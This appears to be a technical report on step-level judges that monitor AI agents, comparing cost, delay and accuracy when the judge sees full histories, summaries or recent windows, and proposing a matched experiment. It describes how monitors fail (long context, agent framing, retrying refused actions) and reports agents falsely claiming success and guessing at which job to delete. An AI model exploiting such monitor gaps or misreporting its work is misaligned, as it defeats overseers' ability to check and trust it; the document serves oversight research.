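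The summary is the cheapest method on Claude Haiku 5.5 because Anthropic charges more for long prompts on that model. Judging the example costs about 8 cents with a summary rewritten every ten steps, 20 cents with a single reading, and $1.56 with the full history read from a cache.

Discounts for slow requests favour judging after the run. Anthropic halves the price of requests in a batch, which would reduce the cost of the single reading to 0.20 million units at the example's ratios. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests on GPT-6.2 Astra with a two-hour completion window, and 40% off with an eight-hour window.

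### How long the agent waits

A judge's delay comes mainly from reading new text and writing the verdict. Suppose a model reads 10,000 new tokens per second and writes 50. The table gives the approximate delay at step 150, excluding time spent in queues and loading the cache.

| Method | Time until the verdict | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no cache | 25 seconds | Nothing |
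| Full history from a cache | 2.2 seconds | Nothing |
| Summary at every step | 2.3 seconds | 20 seconds of writing |
| Window of five steps | 2.8 seconds | Nothing |
| Judged every fifth step | 2.8 seconds | Four steps without a verdict |
| Summary every ten steps | 2.2 seconds | 20 seconds of writing |
| One reading after the run | About seven minutes after the run ends | Nothing |

These speeds are only illustrative, and attention would slow the uncached judge further on long prompts.

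If a judge writes its verdict before its summary, the agent can run its tool while the judge finishes the summary. If the summary comes first, the agent waits an extra 20 seconds at every step, or more than an hour over the run. Even with the verdict first, the judge can't start on the next step until the summary is complete, so a fast agent would still have to wait. Having the judge rewrite the summary only every ten steps limits this delay to 20 points in the run.

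Writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning adds 40 seconds to each verdict, however much the judge reads. Anthropic's fast mode can write up to 2.5 times as quickly, at twice the price on its current models. But according to Anthropic, changing the speed setting invalidates the cached conversation, so a developer who turned on fast mode partway through a run would have to pay to cache the whole history again.

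### The bill and the computing work

Reading the full history from a cache does much better on a developer's own machines than on a provider's bill. Over the 200-step example, the model processes 302,000 new input tokens and writes 20,000, the same as for a single reading after the run. Rewriting a summary at every step takes 501,000 input tokens and 220,000 output tokens, and a five-step window without block dropping takes 1.49 million input tokens. Rewriting the summary every ten steps takes only 321,000 input tokens and 40,000 output tokens, so it does well both on a developer's own machines and on a provider's bill.

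The full history requires about 49 billion comparisons in each attention unit of every layer, while the summary rewritten at every step requires under 3 billion. By Alderson's estimate of cache size, the full history also takes up about 9 gigabytes of memory at the end of the run, compared with less than 0.2 for the rewritten summary. The memory needed for one judge that uses the full history could therefore serve about 50 judges that use summaries.

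The judge fetches its cache for every output token, which adds up over the run to about 92 terabytes with the full history and 33 terabytes with the summary. This ratio is smaller than the ratio of the cache sizes because the judge writes 11 times as many tokens when it uses the summary.

Newer models may make the full history cheaper to serve. DeepSeek (2026) reports that the cache of its V4.1-Flash model needs a quarter of the processor memory and an eighth of the solid-state storage that the previous generation's cache needed. The model uses 8 billion parameters to process each input token and 16 billion to write each output token, so a long summary remains relatively expensive to produce.

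A customer's bill may not include any of this work. Under its ChatGPT Enterprise rate card, OpenAI doesn't charge for cache writes in Codex. Its auto-review safety checks are free to users who sign in with a ChatGPT account, so OpenAI bears the cost of judging their agents' actions.

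## How accuracy changes when the judge sees a shortened history

Shortening the history can make verdicts worse or better. If the message in which the customer named order #W2378156 is removed, the judge can't tell whether the agent invented the number. But when the judge has to find that message in 300,000 tokens, it may overlook it or give weight to something irrelevant, and a shorter history should reduce those errors.

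Both effects can occur in the same run. Suppose the judge gets a share $l$ of its verdicts right with the full history and wrong with the shortened one, because the deciding text is gone. Suppose it gets a share $d$ wrong with the full history and right with the shortened one, because the extra text distracted it. Shortening then changes accuracy by

$$d - l.$$

If shortening the history corrects 5% of verdicts and makes another 5% wrong, accuracy stays the same even though one verdict in ten has changed. The new errors may be more serious than the old ones, and a developer who compares only overall accuracy would miss this. For example, approving an action that the user ruled out 100 steps ago can do more damage than wrongly flagging a harmless search.

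Even a judge with the full history may lack information it needs. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that an agent's history doesn't always show what its actions did to files or the screen, and that some code has to be run before anyone can judge it. Accuracy with the full history is therefore a baseline, and a judge that could also check those effects or run the code could do better.

### PRInTS with five different inputs

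Lee and colleagues tested how the judge's input affects results by changing only the history given to PRInTS. It received the full history, the latest one, two or four steps, or its own summary. The agent, Qwen3-32B, always worked from the full history, again with four candidates per step. The table gives the share of questions the agent answered correctly, averaged over three runs. The last column averages the three question sets with equal weight.

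| What the judge saw | FRAMES | GAIA level 1 | GAIA level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 49.3% | 35.1% | 23.7% | 36.0% |
| Full history | 55.7% | 38.5% | 24.4% | 39.5% |
| Last four steps | 57.0% | 37.6% | 25.0% | 39.9% |
| Last two steps | 61.0% | 44.5% | 26.9% | 44.1% |
| Last step | 56.3% | 44.5% | 25.7% | 42.2% |
| Summary | 58.7% | 49.6% | 33.3% | 47.2% |

The summary beat the full history by 7.7 points on average while requiring less reading. Lee and colleagues conclude that one step gives the judge too little context, while four steps or more add noise. A summary avoids both problems by keeping the important findings from the whole run.

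The summary's lead over the last two steps disappears if every question counts equally, because FRAMES has 300 questions and the two GAIA levels have about 39 and 52. The agent would then have answered 54.8% correctly with the last two steps and 54.4% with the summary. The summary's lead over the full history is more robust, but it amounts to only about nine questions on FRAMES and four or five on each GAIA level.

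It's also unclear whether length caused the drop in accuracy. PRInTS learned to score steps from summaries, and Lee and colleagues don't state whether they retrained it for the other inputs. If they didn't, the test partly measures how a 4-billion-parameter model performs on a kind of input it never saw in training. Going from two steps to four lowered the average by 4.2 points, but going from four steps to the full history lowered it by only another 0.4. If length were the main problem, the full history should have lowered the average much more than four steps did. A few long web pages could partly explain this, since they can make even four steps hard to read.

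A summary alone doesn't guarantee good results. The pair of separate models, with Qwen3-32B as the summarizer, averaged 42.9%, slightly below the 44.1% for PRInTS when it was given the last two steps and no summary.

The test measures how many questions the agent answered, which is only indirect evidence about the judge's verdicts. Each choice changes what the agent does next, so one different score early in a run can change the rest of it. Choosing among candidates also hides some errors. If the full history made the judge score all four candidates a point too high, the agent would still take the same one, but a guardrail that blocked actions below a fixed score would let more actions through.

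### Auto mode with a fuller transcript

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic compared this input with others and found that adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse on the test set of overeager actions. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

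Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. A judge can overlook evidence when there is too much text. Separately, a judge that reads everything carefully may still believe the agent's claim that a file is definitely its own. A more capable judge might cope better with a long transcript, but the agent's arguments could mislead it even in a short one.

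Anthropic added the prose and the tool results together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Anthropic also published no scores for the alternative inputs. The test set had only 52 actions, so each one changes the miss rate by about two percentage points.

With only the tool calls, the classifier lacked the evidence that made many actions acceptable, so its errors shifted towards blocking too much.

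The same classifier seems to have done better when Anthropic later added facts about the environment, so more information doesn't always hurt. But those facts were short and chosen for what the classifier has to check, and a developer can supply them only if they know in advance what will matter.

### Judging a final report from part of a run

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, varied how much of a run a judge saw when it had to detect false claims of success. In many runs, the agent couldn't complete the task as requested because a file was missing or a tool was broken. The judge had to decide whether the agent's final report hid this from the user.

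Two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, judged runs by three small agents. They always saw the task, the files and the final report, along with either none of the run, the last 30% of it, or all of it. The scores below are averages over the three agents. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, and AUROC measures how well the judge ranks false reports above honest ones.

| Judge | What it saw | Tokens per run | F1 | AUROC |
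|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Final report | 1,160 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Report and last 30% | 2,700 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Report and full run | 4,960 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Final report | 1,160 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Report and last 30% | 2,930 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Report and full run | 5,540 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 did much better with the end of the run than with the report alone, but adding the rest of the run nearly doubled the tokens without improving the scores. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from the extra text. Its F1 fell from 0.70 with the report alone to 0.62 with the full run when it judged runs by one agent, Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues suspect that tool errors, drafts and irrelevant reasoning distracted the judges.

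The full runs were only about 5,000 tokens long, no longer than three or four steps of the 200-step example. If that was enough to distract GPT-4o-mini, the result may reflect the limits of an old, small model more than the effect of long histories. In this task, the evidence the judge needs is also often near the end of the run, because the judge gives one verdict on the final report and the agent often deals with a missing file shortly before writing it. An online judge at step 150 may instead need information from step 3.

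Xu and colleagues' own detector suggests that the beginning matters too. It uses the agent model's internal state at the first step, at the few steps before the report, and at the report itself. Leaving out the first step lowered F1 by 6 to 11 points, depending on the agent, while leaving out the steps before the report lowered it by less than two. The first step contains the original request, so this somewhat supports always keeping the request in a shortened history. But the agent had the earlier steps in its context, so each later state reflects the whole run up to that point, and these results don't show how well a judge would do without the earlier steps.

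The runs also show how an agent's own account can hide a failure. On tasks that it couldn't complete as requested, Qwen3-8B gave a misleading report in 73.6% of runs. Telling it to report its limitations honestly reduced this to 33.1%. In one run, a larger model, Qwen3-14B, had to download the proceedings of a 2033 physics meeting and summarise them. The file it saved contained only an error message, but the agent wrote a summary anyway and reported that the work was complete. A judge would have no reason to doubt this report unless it also read the tool result, which would show the error.

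### More context, up to a point

Too much input can make a judge approve every run. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) describes CRATE, which decides whether a phone agent has completed its task. CRATE first notes what each action did, then reaches a verdict from these notes. When the model Qwen2.5VL got the raw screenshots and actions instead, it labelled every run a success, though only 48% had succeeded.

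Removing the raw record raised that figure to 88%. However, the final screen alone left out too much about how the run had gone, and CRATE's notes on each step gave better results overall than either alternative. This supports summarising steps for a judge that handles long inputs badly. But CRATE writes separate notes for each step, so the result doesn't show how reliable a summary remains after many rewrites.

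Models differ in how accurately they judge long runs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on runs of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short runs but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-run results didn't predict the drop. A developer therefore has to test the judge on runs as long as the ones it will judge. However, comparing short runs with long ones doesn't isolate the effect of distraction. The judges in Who&When also did worse on longer logs, but those logs may have contained harder errors.

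The user's request is the clearest example of text that a judge needs to see. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 4,897 tool calls by agents doing security tests, where attacking the wrong computer can be a crime. Professional security testers labelled each call as inside or outside the permitted scope. When the judges saw only a general policy and the proposed call, they caught almost none of the violations, because the list of permitted targets was in the user's request. The request takes up few tokens, so removing it would save little.

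A longer history also gives an attacker more chances to influence the judge. Caldwell and colleagues note that tool results can contain text from the system the agent is testing. In such cases, removing the tool results can make the judge safer, even if the judge loses some evidence.

### What a shortened history loses

Exact values are easy to lose because a summary reads just as well without them. If the summarizer swaps two digits in an order number, the result still looks like an order number, and the judge may reject a correct request or approve a wrong one. Leaving the number out is less harmful, since a judge can notice the gap and look up the original.

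A summary can also keep a fact without recording where it came from. The customer could have written "The order is #W2378156", or the agent could have found it in a database or made it up. PRInTS lists verified facts under confirmed knowledge, but its prompt doesn't require their sources. Auto mode has the same problem with names such as "job abc123".

The source of a fact matters even when the fact is real. In an incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The job existed, but it could have belonged to someone else. A summary that listed it as the user's job would have hidden the fact that the agent was guessing.

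Early constraints are at risk of being left out of a shortened history because they may not matter for many steps. If a user says at the start that the agent must not contact customers, a summarizer may drop the rule during a long stretch of programming, and the judge won't see it when the agent later drafts an email.

Delegation can hide a constraint from the judge even when no text is cut. When an agent hands part of its task to another agent, the second agent's record begins with the first agent's instruction, where the user's message would normally be. A judge that sees only this record may treat everything in it as authorised by the user. To prevent this, Claude Code runs its classifier at the handoff, when the user's request is still available.

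A judge that sees only a window of recent steps can miss the link between an action and its consequences. Suppose the agent writes a harmful script at step 10 and runs it at step 60. With a 13-step window, the judge sees the command that runs the file but not what the file contains. Auto mode's classifier can check the script because it keeps earlier tool calls, including the code the agent wrote.

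Repeated small errors are hard to detect because each one looks harmless. An agent that rounds prices incorrectly on every invoice has a serious fault, but a summarizer may reduce its work to "updated the invoices". Caldwell and colleagues point out that a judge with no memory of earlier calls also lets an agent try variations of a refused action until one gets through. If each variation had a 5% chance of approval, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one approval. A program can count refusals outside the judge's prompt. Claude Code does this and stops the agent after three refusals in a row.

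| Evidence | Rewritten summary | Window of recent steps | User messages and tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | May disappear or change | Only recent ones remain | Remain if they appear in a message or call |
| Sources of facts | Disappear unless the summarizer records them | Disappear for older facts | Disappear for facts from tool results |
| Early constraints | Remain only if every rewrite keeps them | Disappear unless the program keeps the request | Remain if the user stated them |
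| Repeated small errors | May merge into one general statement | Disappear if they are far apart | Often visible in the calls |

### Losses over many rewrites

If every rewrite has the same chance $q$ of keeping a fact, as assumed in the earlier order number example, the fact's chance of surviving $m$ rewrites is $q^m$. With $q$ at 99%, the chance of surviving 100 rewrites is 37%. This is only an illustration, since no study cited here measures $q$ for a step judge's summaries.

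A developer can't predict the long-run loss from a single rewrite, because some facts are much more likely to survive than others. Suppose half the facts in a summary are so prominent that the model always keeps them, while each of the others has a 98% chance of surviving a rewrite. The average loss in the first rewrite is still 1%, but after 100 rewrites 57% of the facts remain, compared with 37% if every fact had a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite. Almost all of the missing facts are minor details, whose importance is the hardest to recognize in advance.

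A lost fact can also return to the summary without its source. If the summary drops the order number at step 40 and the agent uses it again at step 90, the summarizer will probably add it back. But the summarizer now has only the agent's use of the number, not the customer's message that gave it. The restored number is correct, but an invented one would look the same in the summary.

Losing a fact causes a wrong verdict only if the judge needs that fact later. Suppose 20% of verdicts depend on an old fact, the summary has lost a quarter of those facts, and the judge gets half of the affected verdicts wrong because of the missing facts. The summary then adds errors to 2.5% of verdicts. If it also prevented errors on more than 2.5% of verdicts by removing distracting history, it would be more accurate overall. None of the studies above measures these quantities separately, so their results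 can't show how the balance between added and prevented errors would change over a longer run.

### An experiment that would separate the two effects

A matched experiment would use recorded runs, so that every version of the judge evaluates the same steps. To test whether a judge has kept a piece of evidence, researchers could prepare two histories that differ only in the line where the customer names an order. The customer names #W2378156 in the first history and a different order in the second. The agent then makes the same request for #W2378156 in both, which is correct in the first and wrong in the second. A judge that gives both the same verdict has either lost the deciding line or failed to use it.

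The researchers could place that line 5, 50 or 150 steps before the request to measure how accuracy changes with distance. They could also check whether each summary still contains the order number, to tell whether the summarizer dropped it or the judge overlooked it.

To measure distraction, they would have to vary the length of the history separately from the evidence in it:

| | Short history | Long history |
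|---|---|---|
| With the deciding line | A short excerpt that contains it | The full record |
| Without the deciding line | The same excerpt without it | The full record without it |

If the judge is more accurate with a short excerpt than with the full record, and both contain the deciding line, the extra text is distracting it. The drop in accuracy when that line is removed from the excerpt shows how much the judge depends on it. The researchers could then test windows, filters and summaries on the same steps and see how close each comes to the accuracy achieved with the excerpt that contains the line. They should test both a summary rewritten at every step and one rewritten every ten steps, because the two lose information at different rates.

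A study that shortens the history has to ask the judge the same question in every condition, or it could easily mistake an effect of the question for an effect of the history. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a paper that shares its name with Pydantic's tool, gave a judge full runs and changed only the task. On 200 runs whose faults hadn't changed the agent's final reply, detection rose by 31 percentage points when the judge was asked to check the steps and name the one that failed, instead of judging the outcome.

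Some verdicts will also change by chance or because of the software. When *trajectory-judge* reran its outcome judge on a newer version of the serving program, the new verdicts matched the old ones on only 289 of 400 runs. The researchers should repeat some verdicts with the same input and subtract the rate at which they change. If they use a trained judge such as PRInTS, they should train a separate copy for each kind of input. Otherwise, the judge will have an advantage on the kind it was trained on.

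ScopeJudge comes close to this design. Caldwell and colleagues gave the same judges five amounts of context for the same recorded calls, from the policy alone to the full transcript. One includes summaries of tool results, but the judge's model summarises each result separately and never rewrites an earlier summary. The full transcript adds both the agent's reasoning and the complete tool results, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Runs average about 49 calls, so a test of 200-step runs would need new data.

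Other data sets could help with particular parts of the experiment. Wang and colleagues labelled some runs with hundreds of steps, but their labels cover progress on subgoals and not the full range of errors. Pisupati and colleagues had people check judges' verdicts on single steps, which would help establish whether a verdict is right. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) provides pairs of coding-agent runs that share a task and diverge at the step where one agent first goes beyond the task. But language models generated these runs, which average only 12.7 steps.

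The experiment would need many faulty steps to detect a small effect. If two inputs lead to different verdicts on 10% of faulty steps, an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference in the miss rate would require about 2,000 faulty steps, at the usual 5% significance level. ScopeJudge has about 377 violations, enough to detect a difference of around five points at best. In practice, the experiment would need more steps than these estimates suggest, because errors from the same run tend to be similar.

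Paying people to label the steps would probably cost more than running the judge. At Claude Opus 5 prices, judging 50 runs like the 200-step example would cost about $875 with the full history read from a cache and $410 with a summary rewritten at every step. Wang and colleagues' annotators took more than four minutes per label. At that rate, labelling all 10,000 steps once would take about 740 hours. Planting known errors would reduce the labelling time, but the experiment should also include natural errors, since planted ones may be easier to find.

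The results should report missed errors, false alarms and delays separately. StepShield's Early Intervention Rate measures how often a judge flags a run within three steps of the first violation, but it counts only the runs that the judge flags, so a judge that flagged one run out of 100, on time, would get a perfect score. Counting only how many bad runs a judge flags can be just as misleading. One set of 847 fixed rules flagged 86% of the bad runs, but more than three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong.

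Recorded runs can't show how an agent would respond to the verdicts. A judge that raises more false alarms might send the agent back to check its work, which could waste steps or lead it to find a real mistake. To measure this, the researchers could let the same judges guide new runs, as Lee and colleagues did, and count how many tasks the agent completes. They could then check whether the input that gives the most accurate verdicts also helps the agent most.
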